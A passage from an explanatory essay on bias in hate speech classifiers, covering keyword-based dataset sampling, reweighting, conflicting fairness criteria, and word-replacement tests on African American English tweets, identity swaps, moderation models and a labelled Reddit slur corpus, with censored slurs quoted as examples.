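Most researchers instead look where they expect to find abuse. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 relied at least partly on keyword searches. For their 2017 dataset, Davidson and colleagues took search terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. They found 33,458 users who had written such terms, downloaded those users' tweets, and drew about 25,000 that contained a term from the lexicon. Annotators labelled 5% of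 these tweets hate speech and 76% offensive. Some of the harmless tweets were included only because the lexicon contains words like "bird" and "charlie".

Collecting tweets by keyword search affects a word's abuse rate differently depending on whether the word is a search term. If it is, the search needn't distort the rate, because a random draw from tweets containing a slur has the same abusive share as all tweets containing it. But a tweet with some other word, such as "football", is included only if it also contains a search term, so most harmless tweets about football are missing. The search also inflates the average abuse rate that each word is compared with. In a dataset where 81% of tweets are hateful or offensive, a slur that people use abusively 60% of the time would fall below the average and look like a sign of a harmless tweet.

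Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the search also over-represented AAE in the 2017 dataset, because some lexicon terms associated with AAE speakers were more frequent on Twitter than the other terms in the lexicon.

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tried to stay closer to a natural sample. They drew 87.5% of their tweets at random and "boosted" the dataset with tweets that contained an offensive word and that a sentiment program scored as strongly negative. When they compared 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones, almost half of the total were abusive or hateful, and random tweets contributed only about 4 percentage points. If both figures are shares of all 20,000, about 8% of the random tweets and nearly 90% of the boosted ones were abusive or hateful. At those rates, about 18% of the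 full dataset would be abusive or hateful, which is close to the published figure of 18.5%.

The sentiment filter distorts the abuse rate among tweets that contain a slur. Suppose 100 tweets contain the slur, 10 of them abusive and 90 friendly, and the filter keeps 60% of the abusive ones and 10% of the friendly ones. It keeps 6 abusive tweets and 9 friendly ones, so the abuse rate rises from 10% to 40%.

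Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, still count the Founta dataset as close to random. They worry much more about datasets whose creators chose the topics. Many of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset are about women as football commentators, so "football" and "commentator" occur almost exclusively in abusive tweets. They trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so it wrongly flagged at least 68% of the harmless ones. Identity words can have the same problem. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

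The collection method created the association with "football", but Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used no keywords to collect the Wikipedia comments in *Ex Machina*. They labelled 37,611 random comments, of which 0.9% were personal attacks. They also labelled 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Jigsaw's toxicity corpus, 9.6% of which is toxic, grew out of the same project.

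If the toxicity corpus oversampled abusive comments regardless of their wording, the odds of toxicity rose by the same factor for every word. If the natural rate is 0.9%, that factor is about 11.7. Dividing the odds for "gay" by 11.7 lowers the share of toxic comments from 57.4% to perhaps 10% on ordinary talk pages, which is still about eleven times the average. Oversampling can explain why the rate for "gay" is so high in the corpus, but not why it is so far above the rate for other words. The more likely reason for that gap is that people on Wikipedia often used "gay" as an insult.

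### Four assumptions and a weight

Researchers can undo oversampling with a standard method if they know how they drew the sample. In *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019), researchers oversampled tweets that a classifier flagged as abusive, recorded each tweet's chance of selection, and then gave the oversampled tweets less weight, so the weighted sample represents Twitter as it was.

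Zhang and colleagues use similar mathematics to represent a world that nobody has observed. They imagine an ideal distribution of comments without discrimination, and treat the real dataset as a biased selection from it. Write Q for probabilities in the ideal distribution and P for probabilities in the dataset. A comment has a text x, a label y and identity words z, and S = 1 means that the comment got into the dataset. The method needs four assumptions:

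1. P(x, y, z) = Q(x, y, z | S = 1). The dataset is the selected part of the ideal distribution.
2. Q(y | z) = Q(y). In the ideal distribution, identity words carry no information about the label.
3. Q(S = 1 | x, y, z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) > 0. Selection depends on the label and the identity words but on nothing else in the text, and every combination has some chance of selection.
4. P(z) = Q(z). Selection doesn't change how common each identity word is, so Q(S = 1 | z) = Q(S = 1).

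Each comment then gets the weight

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

The proof starts from the denominator. By assumption 1 and Bayes' rule,

P(y | z) = Q(y | z, S = 1) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) × Q(y | z) / Q(S = 1 | z)

Assumption 2 turns Q(y | z) into Q(y), and assumption 4 turns Q(S = 1 | z) into Q(S = 1). Putting the result into the weight, Q(y) cancels:

w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

So a comment of a kind that was half as likely as average to be selected counts double. Assumption 3 allows us to add x to the condition in the denominator, and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

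w = Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z)

The weight w is how common a comment is in the ideal distribution divided by how common it is in the dataset. If we multiply a classifier's error on each comment by w, the average over the dataset equals the average unweighted error over the ideal distribution. A classifier trained to minimise the weighted error is therefore learning from the ideal distribution, if the four assumptions hold.

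Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the dataset's overall rates, 9.6% toxic and 90.4% harmless. For comments containing "gay", the weights are then

toxic: 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17

harmless: 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12

After reweighting, the 498 toxic comments with "gay" count as 83, and the 370 harmless ones count as 785. The total is still 868, as assumption 4 requires, and the toxic share is 83 / 868 = 9.6%.

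Taken literally, the selection story would make a toxic comment with "gay" almost 13 times as likely to enter the dataset as a harmless one, but nobody collected Wikipedia comments that way. Zhang and colleagues call their selection rule "social prejudice", and it covers everything that makes the real world differ from the ideal one, including insults that people really wrote.

The 9.6% target also comes from how the dataset was collected, since attacks make up only about 1% of random talk-page comments. With the 2017 Davidson dataset, the same choice of Q(y) would set the weighted abuse rate at 81% for tweets with any identity word. Twitter has no single natural rate to use instead, since Tonneau and colleagues found hate in 1.7% of Indian tweets and 0.2% of Kenyan ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cautions that a pooled average doesn't represent users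 in the worst-affected communities. The weights stop identity words from predicting the label, but they don't make abuse as rare as it is outside the dataset.

### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12,097 tweets labeled for sexism from the two Waseem datasets, on the Wikipedia comments, and on Jigsaw's 1.8 million forum comments. They estimated P(y | z) with random forests. For the two comment datasets, z also included the comment's length, so the weights they used for "gay" varied with length around 0.17 and 2.12.

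They compared weighting against both no correction and an existing remedy. For the tweets, the remedy was adding copies with the genders swapped (such as "he" to "she"). For the comments, it was adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues had done. The table gives averages over ten runs. The "spread" columns sum the identity terms' differences in error rate on template sentences, as Dixon and colleagues did.

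| Dataset and method | AUC, own test data | AUC, templates | False positive spread | False negative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets: none | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Sexist tweets: gender swap | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Sexist tweets: weights | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia: none | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| Wikipedia: added examples | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
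| Wikipedia: weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Forum comments: none | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| Forum comments: added examples | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Forum comments: weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

Weighting reduced the false positive spread by 35% on Wikipedia and by 97% on the forum comments, without any new data. The forum reduction is partly due to how few false positives remained, as the overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. The false negative rate also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the classifier did not reduce false positives by missing more abuse.

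Reweighting worked less well on the tweets. Even with weights, the classifier ranked a sexist template sentence above a harmless one only 69% of the time. These tweets also include the ones about football commentators, and weights based on gender words aren't designed to correct what a classifier learns about "football". Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they ignore selection by topic.

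On the datasets' own test data, AUC fell each time, by between 0.004 and 0.023. Some loss is expected, since identity words do predict the labels there and the classifier is trained with weights that make it ignore that relationship. The templates satisfy assumption 2 by design, so we can use them to measure how well the method achieves its goal, but not to judge whether the goal is right or worth the loss in AUC.

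Zhang and colleagues also checked the weighted forum data. Before weighting, "gay" appeared in 1.29% of toxic comments and 0.35% of all comments. Afterwards, the figures were 0.39% and 0.34%. A gap remained for "white", which appeared in 2.89% of toxic comments and 2.14% of all comments after weighting. The gap for "American" didn't shrink, presumably because the weights used raters' tags for the identities in each comment, and those tags didn't cover nationality.

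### When the fairness criteria agree

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to prefer a distribution with equal abuse rates: it stops three definitions of fairness from conflicting. Their theorem starts from a classifier with "equalized odds", meaning the same false positive and false negative rates for every identity word. If the abuse rate is also the same for every word, the classifier has both "statistical parity", meaning equal flag rates, and "predictive parity", meaning that the same share of flagged comments is toxic for every word. Part of this theorem also underlies the word-only comparison.

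A classifier that catches 80% of toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever words they contain, shows why the abuse rates matter:

| | Abuse rate of 57.4% ("gay") | Abuse rate of 9.6% (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 48.1% | 12.2% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 95.6% | 63.0% |

The error rates are identical, but the other two criteria fail badly. If the abuse rate for "gay" were also 9.6%, the two columns would be the same.

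Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied the conflict in the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that high-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by

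FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and FNR (the share of true cases that the tool misses), their false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. With base rates of 57.4% for "gay" and 9.6% on average, the factor is almost 13.

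*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that when base rates differ, only perfect prediction avoids this conflict. A classifier can still combine predictive parity with equal detection of true cases if we accept unequal false positive rates. Equal base rates remove the conflict, but meeting all the criteria then proves little about a classifier's quality. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) notes that in that case, giving everyone the same score satisfies statistical parity and the other fairness conditions it considers.

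Weighting the test data doesn't resolve the conflict for a classifier in use, either. If weights depend only on the label and the word, all harmless comments with "gay" get the same weight, so the false positive rate for "gay" stays the same. Only the flag rate and the share of correct flags change, and only in the weighted data. The classifier in the table would still flag 48.1% of the unweighted comments with "gay". The weights are useful in training, where they change what the classifier learns.

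### Whether a word should count as evidence

For "gay", assumption 2 is a defensible norm. Someone who uses the word harmlessly shouldn't have to write a more obviously friendly sentence than other people just because strangers use the word as an insult. Also, the rate an uncorrected classifier learns may be more than five times too high for ordinary talk pages.

If "gay" really is more common in toxic comments, a classifier that follows the norm and ignores this will miss some abuse, especially in short comments with few other clues, and some of that abuse will target gay people. On Wikipedia, the measured AUC was 0.956 instead of 0.960, which seems an acceptable loss.

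*Competency Problems* (2021) extends the norm to every word. It argues that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because meaning comes from how words combine. This has some appeal even for slurs, since the rest of the sentence often distinguishes an insult from a friendly use. But the rest of a short post often doesn't show which is meant, and then it would be strange to ignore how people usually use the word. Davidson and colleagues found in 2017 that "n\*gga" and "b\*tch" occur in both hateful and merely offensive tweets, whereas "f\*ggot" and "n\*gger" are generally associated with hate speech.

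If 80% of posts containing a slur are abusive in a corpus where the average is 9.6%, the abusive posts with the slur get a weight of 0.12 and the harmless ones get 4.52, so one harmless post counts as much as 38 abusive ones. The classifier would learn that the slur is not a sign of abuse. If an annotator mislabelled a few insults as harmless, those posts would also get 38 times the weight of posts labelled abusive. Under a policy that bans the slur, no post containing it is harmless, so no weights could bring the slur's abuse rate down to the average.

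Assumption 3 is also doubtful for real datasets. Founta and colleagues selected posts partly on sentiment, Waseem and Hovy's search terms favoured certain topics, and the Wikipedia corpus favours comments by people in a dispute. If harmless comments with "gay" in such a corpus are mostly arguments about articles, a weight of 2.12 makes those arguments count for more but can't add the missing comments in which people talk about their own lives. Wiegand and colleagues instead recommend collecting more posts that contain the affected words, which is more expensive but can fill such gaps.

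For a reclaimed slur, weighting by the word also does not remove the difference between groups of authors. In the invented example of groups A and B, 10% of A's posts with the slur are abusive and 60% of B's. A weight that depends only on the word and the label multiplies the odds of abuse by the same factor in both groups, so B's odds remain 13.5 times A's. To make the two rates equal, the weights would also have to depend on the author's group.

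## Replacing the word and keeping the sentence: profanity in African American English tweets

Conditioning on a word changes which posts a researcher looks at, and reweighting changes how much each post counts. A researcher can also edit the posts, replacing a slur with a milder word and running the classifier on both versions. The rest of the post is the same, so any change in the flag comes from the replacement.

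This avoids the main weakness of the word-only comparison, because the researcher compares each post only with its own edited version.

The keyword filter from the invented example passed the word-only comparison. But if we replace the slur, the filter no longer flags any of the posts that contained it, which shows that all its flags depended on the slur.

However, the perfect classifier's flags also change when the word is replaced. Suppose the milder word turns every insult into a harmless remark. The classifier then correctly drops its flags on 30 of group A's 300 posts and 18 of group B's 30, lowering the flag rate by 10 percentage points in group A and 60 in group B. The test measures how much a classifier's flags depend on the word, but we need other information to decide whether they should.

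### Rewording 6,000 tweets

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, used this approach to find out which features of AAE lead classifiers to flag it. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, a neural network that processes each word in the context of the words around it. One was trained on the 2017 Davidson dataset and the other on the 50,487 tweets from the Founta dataset that were still on Twitter. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues had scored as at least 90% likely to be AAE.

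To reword the tweets, the researchers needed a list of swear words and a milder substitute for each. They started with the swear words in LIWC, a dictionary that sorts English words into categories, and added others from the tweets because LIWC lacked many that are common in AAE. They found substitutes with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "\*ss" became "butt" and "n\*gga" became "man". This produced about 6,000 reworded tweets.

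The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier put in each class. The "either" rows add the two classes above them.

| Classifier and class | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson: offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson: either | 29.4% | 98.6% | 66.0% |
| Founta: hate speech | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |
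| Founta: abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: either | 25.3% | 95.7% | 56.5% |

Before the rewording, both classifiers flagged nearly all the tweets. Simpler models trained on the same two datasets did much the same in 2019 with tweets containing "n\*gga" or "b\*tch". Rewording removed about a third of the Davidson classifier's flags and two-fifths of the Founta classifier's. It also cut the Founta classifier's hate speech labels by four-fifths.

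Harris and colleagues replaced many different words and reported one result for all of them, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from a reclaimed slur and how much from ordinary swearing.

### Why so many reworded tweets were still flagged

The two classifiers flagged 66% and 57% of the reworded tweets. We calculate from the published rates that they flagged about 20% and 16% of the other 44,000 tweets, even though some of those probably contained swear words too.

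Part of the explanation is that the rewording didn't always work. Harris and colleagues inspected 50 reworded tweets and found that 78% had no swear words left and kept their original meaning. In one example, the program replaced "b\*tches" with "people" but left a hashtag containing "sh\*t".

Failed rewording can't explain most of the remaining flags, though. If the other 22% of tweets were flagged as often as the originals, the classifiers still flagged about 57% and 46% of the successfully reworded tweets. A sample of 50 is small, but even if the true success rate were only 65%, the Davidson classifier would have flagged nearly half of the successfully reworded tweets.

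Some of these tweets may be real insults, since people who swear at someone often say other unpleasant things. Others look harmless. When "Nah you my n\*gga bruh" became "Nah you my man bruh", the Davidson classifier changed its label from hate speech to offensive, and the Founta classifier labeled both versions abusive. Something else in that friendly sentence, or perhaps the new word, was enough to get it flagged.

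Rewording also made some labels harsher:

| Change of label | Davidson classifier | Founta classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to offensive or abusive | 57 | 133 |
| Normal to hate speech | 1 | 12 |
| Offensive or abusive to hate speech | 108 | 217 |

Harris and colleagues describe these cases as rare, at only 3% and 6% of the sample. But few tweets could have moved from normal to a harsher class, because the classifiers had labeled so few of the originals normal. With a sample of 6,000, the Davidson classifier would have left about 80 of the original tweets unflagged, and it flagged 58 of those after the rewording. That is about 70%, slightly more than its flag rate for all reworded tweets, so knowing whether it had flagged the original was almost no help in predicting whether it would flag the reworded version.

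The hate speech labels are even less stable. The Davidson classifier's rate fell only from 2.5% to 1.9% of the 6,000 sampled tweets, or from about 148 tweets to 116, which Harris and colleagues call a slight reduction. But 109 of the 116 gained the label only after the words were replaced, so only about seven tweets kept it. One tweet that gained it was "Too many people got relationship or man problems!" The classifier had labeled the original only offensive, when it had "b\*tches" in place of "people" and "n\*gga" in place of "man".

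The average therefore changes little because large changes in both directions mostly cancel out. A researcher who wants to know how a word affects individual posts should report how many posts gain a flag and how many lose one, as well as the difference between the two counts.

### The choice of replacement

Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment. Harris and colleagues hadn't published their code, so the replication team trained new BERT models on the same two datasets and built their own list of replacements. Bose and Pandey (2023), in *Reproducing the result of the paper "Exploring the ..."*, explain that they replaced each of LIWC's swear words with the word closest to it by cosine similarity, which measures how alike the lists of numbers representing two words are.

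The classifiers again flagged the reworded tweets less often than the originals. But Bose and colleagues found the results "very sensitive" to the list of replacements. They couldn't build a comparable list from the description in the original paper, and weren't able to communicate with the original team before submitting their report.

This sensitivity arises because the effect of a word is always relative to whatever replaces it. Words that occur in similar contexts needn't be equally polite, so the nearest neighbour of a swear word may be another swear word. Replacing "b\*tch" with a different insult could leave the tweet flagged, while replacing it with "woman" or "friend" might remove the flag. If the word is deleted instead, the sentence may no longer make sense.

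The fall from 96% to 64% is therefore specific to one list of replacements. The replication makes it more credible that swear words raise the flag rate, but gives less reason to trust the size of the effect. An auditor could try several lists and report the range of results.

### Four kinds of grammar

Harris and colleagues also wanted to know whether classifiers penalise AAE grammar. They made lists of phrases for four categories and looked for tweets containing at least one phrase from a category:

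| Category | Example | Tweets | Davidson: offensive | Founta: abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspectual markers | "she be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Preverbal markers | "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Word order and multiple negatives | "can't nobody" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |
| All tweets | | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |

The rates barely differ, and Harris and colleagues conclude that these categories have little to do with the classification. They are more cautious about the last category because it has few tweets.

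This half of the study selected tweets that contain a phrase, as the 2019 study selected tweets that contain a word, and compared them with the whole collection without changing any sentences. But the whole collection is AAE, so many tweets without a listed phrase must have other features of the dialect, and the classifiers may penalise those features just as much. If a classifier added the same penalty to every AAE tweet, all five rows would still match.

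The lists are also rough. The one for auxiliary verbs includes "wanna" and "gonna", which most American speakers use, as well as phrases containing "n\*ggas" and "b\*tches". Harris and colleagues suggest that future researchers compare AAE grammar with its Standard English equivalent, for example "they walking too fast" with "they are walking too fast". This would test grammar the same way they tested swear words.

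### From the word's effect to the gap between groups

All 50,000 tweets in the study were AAE, so its results can't tell us how much of the gap between AAE and other tweets comes from swearing. That calculation needs two figures for each group. Write w for the group's word rate, and d for how far the flag rate among posts with the words falls when we replace them. Replacing the words throughout lowers the group's overall flag rate by w × d, so the gap between groups A and B shrinks by

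w_A × d_A − w_B × d_B

For the AAE tweets, w is about 6,000 / 50,000 = 12%. The Davidson classifier's d is 98.6 − 66.0 = 32.6 points, so replacing the words lowers its overall flag rate by about 3.9 points, from 29.4% to 25.4%. The Founta classifier's rate falls by about 4.7 points, from 25.3% to 20.6%. These figures probably understate the effect of swearing, because the sample includes only tweets that the program managed to reword.

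If 4% of white-aligned tweets contained the same words and rewording had the same effect on them, their flag rate under the Davidson classifier would fall by 1.3 points and the gap would shrink by 2.6. If both groups used the words equally often, the gap wouldn't shrink at all, however much swearing affected the classifier's output. Rewording can therefore have a large effect on flags without having a large effect on the gap, because the effect on the gap also depends on how often each group uses the words. Conditioning on the words removes those rates from the comparison.

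Even with white-aligned tweets, the formula wouldn't separate bias from differences in behaviour. In the invented example, replacing the slur closes the whole gap for the keyword filter, and it does the same for the perfect classifier if the replacement also makes the insults harmless.

### Whether a changed flag is a corrected mistake

Replacing a word can change whether a post is abusive. One of the original tweets read, "These b\*tches don't mean us NO good". The Davidson classifier labeled it offensive and the Founta classifier labeled it hateful, but both labeled it normal once "people" replaced "b\*tches". The replacement removes an insult to women, so a careful moderator might also label the two versions differently, although both classifiers may have given too much weight to a common word.

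Harris and colleagues had no labels for abuse in either version. They argue that few of the tweets can be hate speech, since Twitter is moderated and they collected only tweets that had stayed up. This is some reason to doubt the Founta classifier's 27.9%, but it is weak evidence about how common milder abuse is, because moderators may leave it up.

Whether the "offensive" flags were mistakes depends on how the term is defined. Harris and colleagues count any text with profanity as offensive, even if it is harmless. Under that definition, the Davidson classifier correctly flagged nearly all the original tweets and correctly dropped a third of its flags after the rewording. Its mistakes would be among the clean tweets it still flagged. Under a policy that forbids only insults, many of the original flags would also be mistakes.

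To find errors, a researcher can start with posts that annotators labelled harmless and check that the edited versions are also harmless. Any flag on either version is then a false positive, and the difference between the two flag rates is the increase in the false positive rate caused by the word.

### Swapping one identity for another

Identity words seem better suited to replacement, since "gay" and "straight" are equally neutral in many sentences. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) found that a model trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The paper proposed measuring this problem by swapping identity words in real comments and averaging the absolute change in score. For short harmless comments from another forum, the average change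 was 0.14.

Two sentences that differ only in an identity word should sometimes get different scores. People use "That's so gay" as an insult but hardly ever use "That's so straight" that way. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them could harm the more vulnerable group.

They concentrated on comments that raters had labelled non-toxic, because they expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments. If a comment attacks a group through a stereotype, swapping in almost any other group changes its meaning, whereas a harmless comment usually stays harmless. There are exceptions, since "black power" can become "white power".

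Garg and colleagues also trained models to ignore the swaps. One method replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, which brought the average change to zero for the words on their list. But that model gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, so a site that deleted everything above 0.5 would have deleted both. Another method penalized the model during training whenever a swap changed its output. With a strong penalty, both sentences scored 0.14.

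Overall accuracy hardly changed, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.964 for all the models, but the model with the strong penalty missed more toxic comments that mentioned identities. It misclassified 83 comments that the original model had classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had asymmetric counterfactuals, so the identity word may have been a legitimate clue. Among 20 comments that the new model got right and the original model got wrong, none had asymmetric counterfactuals.

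Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve this. The model still learned to treat identity words as nearly interchangeable, and carried that over to toxic comments. Their average change in score after a swap fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

### Choosing which swaps to trust

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to filter out asymmetric swaps automatically. In a hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" would preserve the meaning, but replacing it with "women" would not. The researchers used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each version of a sentence was, and kept only swaps at least as likely as the original.

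They then trained classifiers with a penalty like the one Garg and colleagues had used, and measured them by F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the filtered swaps raised F1 from 78.5 to 82.0, while using every possible swap in non-hateful posts lowered it to 77.6. On posts from the social network Gab, the filtered swaps left F1 at 73.3, and the unfiltered ones lowered it to 70.0.

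The filter seems useful for training, but it is weak evidence that a particular swap preserves the label. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues chose between two swaps, they agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A likely sentence may also differ in meaning from the original. GPT-2 can identify some stereotypes because it learned them from its training text, so the filter depends on the model's own biases.

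Human checks are more reliable. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a language model to remove all references to an identity from comments. In a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, the model changed the women to Jewish men and the headscarves to yarmulkes. Swapping only "Muslim" for "Jewish" would have produced a confusing sentence. Raters then judged whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it still mentioned the original identity, whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original comment, and how close the two were in meaning.

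This largely deals with the problem of changed labels, but it requires human judgements again. It also changes more than one word. If the score falls, the cause could be "Muslim", "headscarves" or the phrasing, so Fryer and colleagues are better able to test how a classifier treats a topic than how it treats a single term.

A slur is harder to replace than an identity word, because a neutral equivalent removes the derogatory meaning that matters to the classification. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by replacing neutral group names with slurs. They started with 110 hateful comments that contained no slurs and that AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch, had missed. After the replacement, AutoMod blocked all 110.

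The comments were hateful in both versions, so every new flag corrected an error. The jump from zero to 100% doesn't apply to hateful comments in general, because the researchers had picked comments that AutoMod missed. In the full audit, AutoMod had caught 22% of hateful comments.

Shukla and colleagues also tested AutoMod on harmless text, using educational or empowering statements that a language model wrote around sensitive phrases from a dataset of offensive posts. Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem from five million queries to five commercial moderation services, which often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

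### Hiding and adding swear words for language models

In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues applied the method to newer systems. They tested four small open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the moderation model Llama Guard 3, and Perspective. Their main test set was HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test hate speech classifiers. They sorted the sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity.

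They made three kinds of edit. They replaced a swear word with a blank placeholder, replaced it with a tag marking it as profanity, or added a general swear word to the end of a clean sentence.

Hiding the word made every system worse at detecting hateful sentences, and Perspective got worse by the most. On harmless sentences with swearing, hiding the word sharply raised accuracy, often to nearly 100%, so the swear words had been causing false positives. Replacing the word with the tag reduced accuracy on hateful sentences much less than replacing it with the blank. This suggests that the systems rely more on whether a sentence contains a swear word than on which one it is.

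Ye and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a word can make a hateful sentence look harmless, so some of the apparent new errors may be correct decisions. Adding a swear word is a better test, because it makes a remark like "the train is late again" rude but not hateful, so a new hate speech label is a mistake. All the systems made many such mistakes, and the larger language models generally lost more accuracy than the smaller ones.

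Asking the language models to reason before answering reduced these mistakes in the larger models but often increased them in the smaller ones. The instructions may have contributed, because they had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

Llama Guard 3 held up best under these edits, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its training for moderation. It did less well on REACT, a multilingual dataset with separate labels for hate and profanity. The table shows the share of texts that each system called hateful without being given examples first, averaged over five combinations of language and target group:

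| System | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, profanity | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0% | 5% | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 8% | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2% | 12% | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 23% | 74% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 17% | 77% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 23% | 58% | 80% |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless texts with profanity, a rate at least as high as any other system's in the table. The texts in these columns are different, so the profane ones may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Because the texts have labels, we can count the 23% as errors, which we couldn't do with the AAE tweets. To find out how many of those errors the swear words caused, someone would have to make the same edits to the REACT texts.

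## How often a slur is abusive, and who decides: labelled slur corpora

The word-only comparison assumes that a slur is abusive equally often in both groups, and most researchers who compared groups had no labels to check this with. Other researchers have collected posts that all contain a slur and asked people to label how each post uses it. These labels directly measure how often posts containing the slur are abusive, but the result depends on which posts the researchers chose and who labelled them.

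### The Reddit Slur-Corpus

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, searched Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019 for "f\*ggot", "n\*gger" and "tr\*nny", which they call the f-slur, n-slur and t-slur. They removed bot comments and the longest and shortest comments from the 2.6 million matches, and kept at most five comments per author. The final Slur-Corpus has 39,811 comments, split almost evenly among the three slurs.

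Kurrek and colleagues chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants for variety in sexuality, ethnicity and gender. They paired annotators who differed as much as possible, and both members of a pair labelled each comment assigned to them. When a pair disagreed, the researchers settled the label themselves.

| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Discussion, quotation and other non-derogatory use | 16,729 | 42.0% |
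| Homonym, such as "tr\*nny" for a car's transmission | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed ("appropriative") | 553 | 1.4% |

Almost half the comments are not derogatory, but only one in 35 of those is a reclaimed use. Most of the other non-derogatory comments discuss the word, quote it, object to it or describe the writer being called it. A classifier that treats a slur as proof of abuse will therefore also flag comments that complain about abuse. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.95 to a comment telling another user that the t-slur is a slur, and 0.89 to one recalling a stranger's racist and homophobic insult.

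The abuse rate also varies by word. About 59% of comments with the f-slur or the t-slur were derogatory, compared with 38% for the n-slur. Nearly all the homonyms were of the t-slur, and excluding them would raise its derogatory share to about 69%. Only 0.16% of the n-slur comments, or about 21, were reclaimed uses. But the team searched for the "-er" spelling, so the n-slur figures don't apply to the "-a" spelling that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2019.

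Differences between communities were larger still. Few comments were derogatory in supportive forums such as askgaybros, about half were in general forums such as politics, and most were in forums hostile to the targeted groups. If groups of authors differ as much as these forums do, the assumption behind the word-only comparison is badly wrong. But a forum is only a rough guide to who its members are, and the labels don't include the author's race, sexuality or gender.

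### Why half the comments were derogatory

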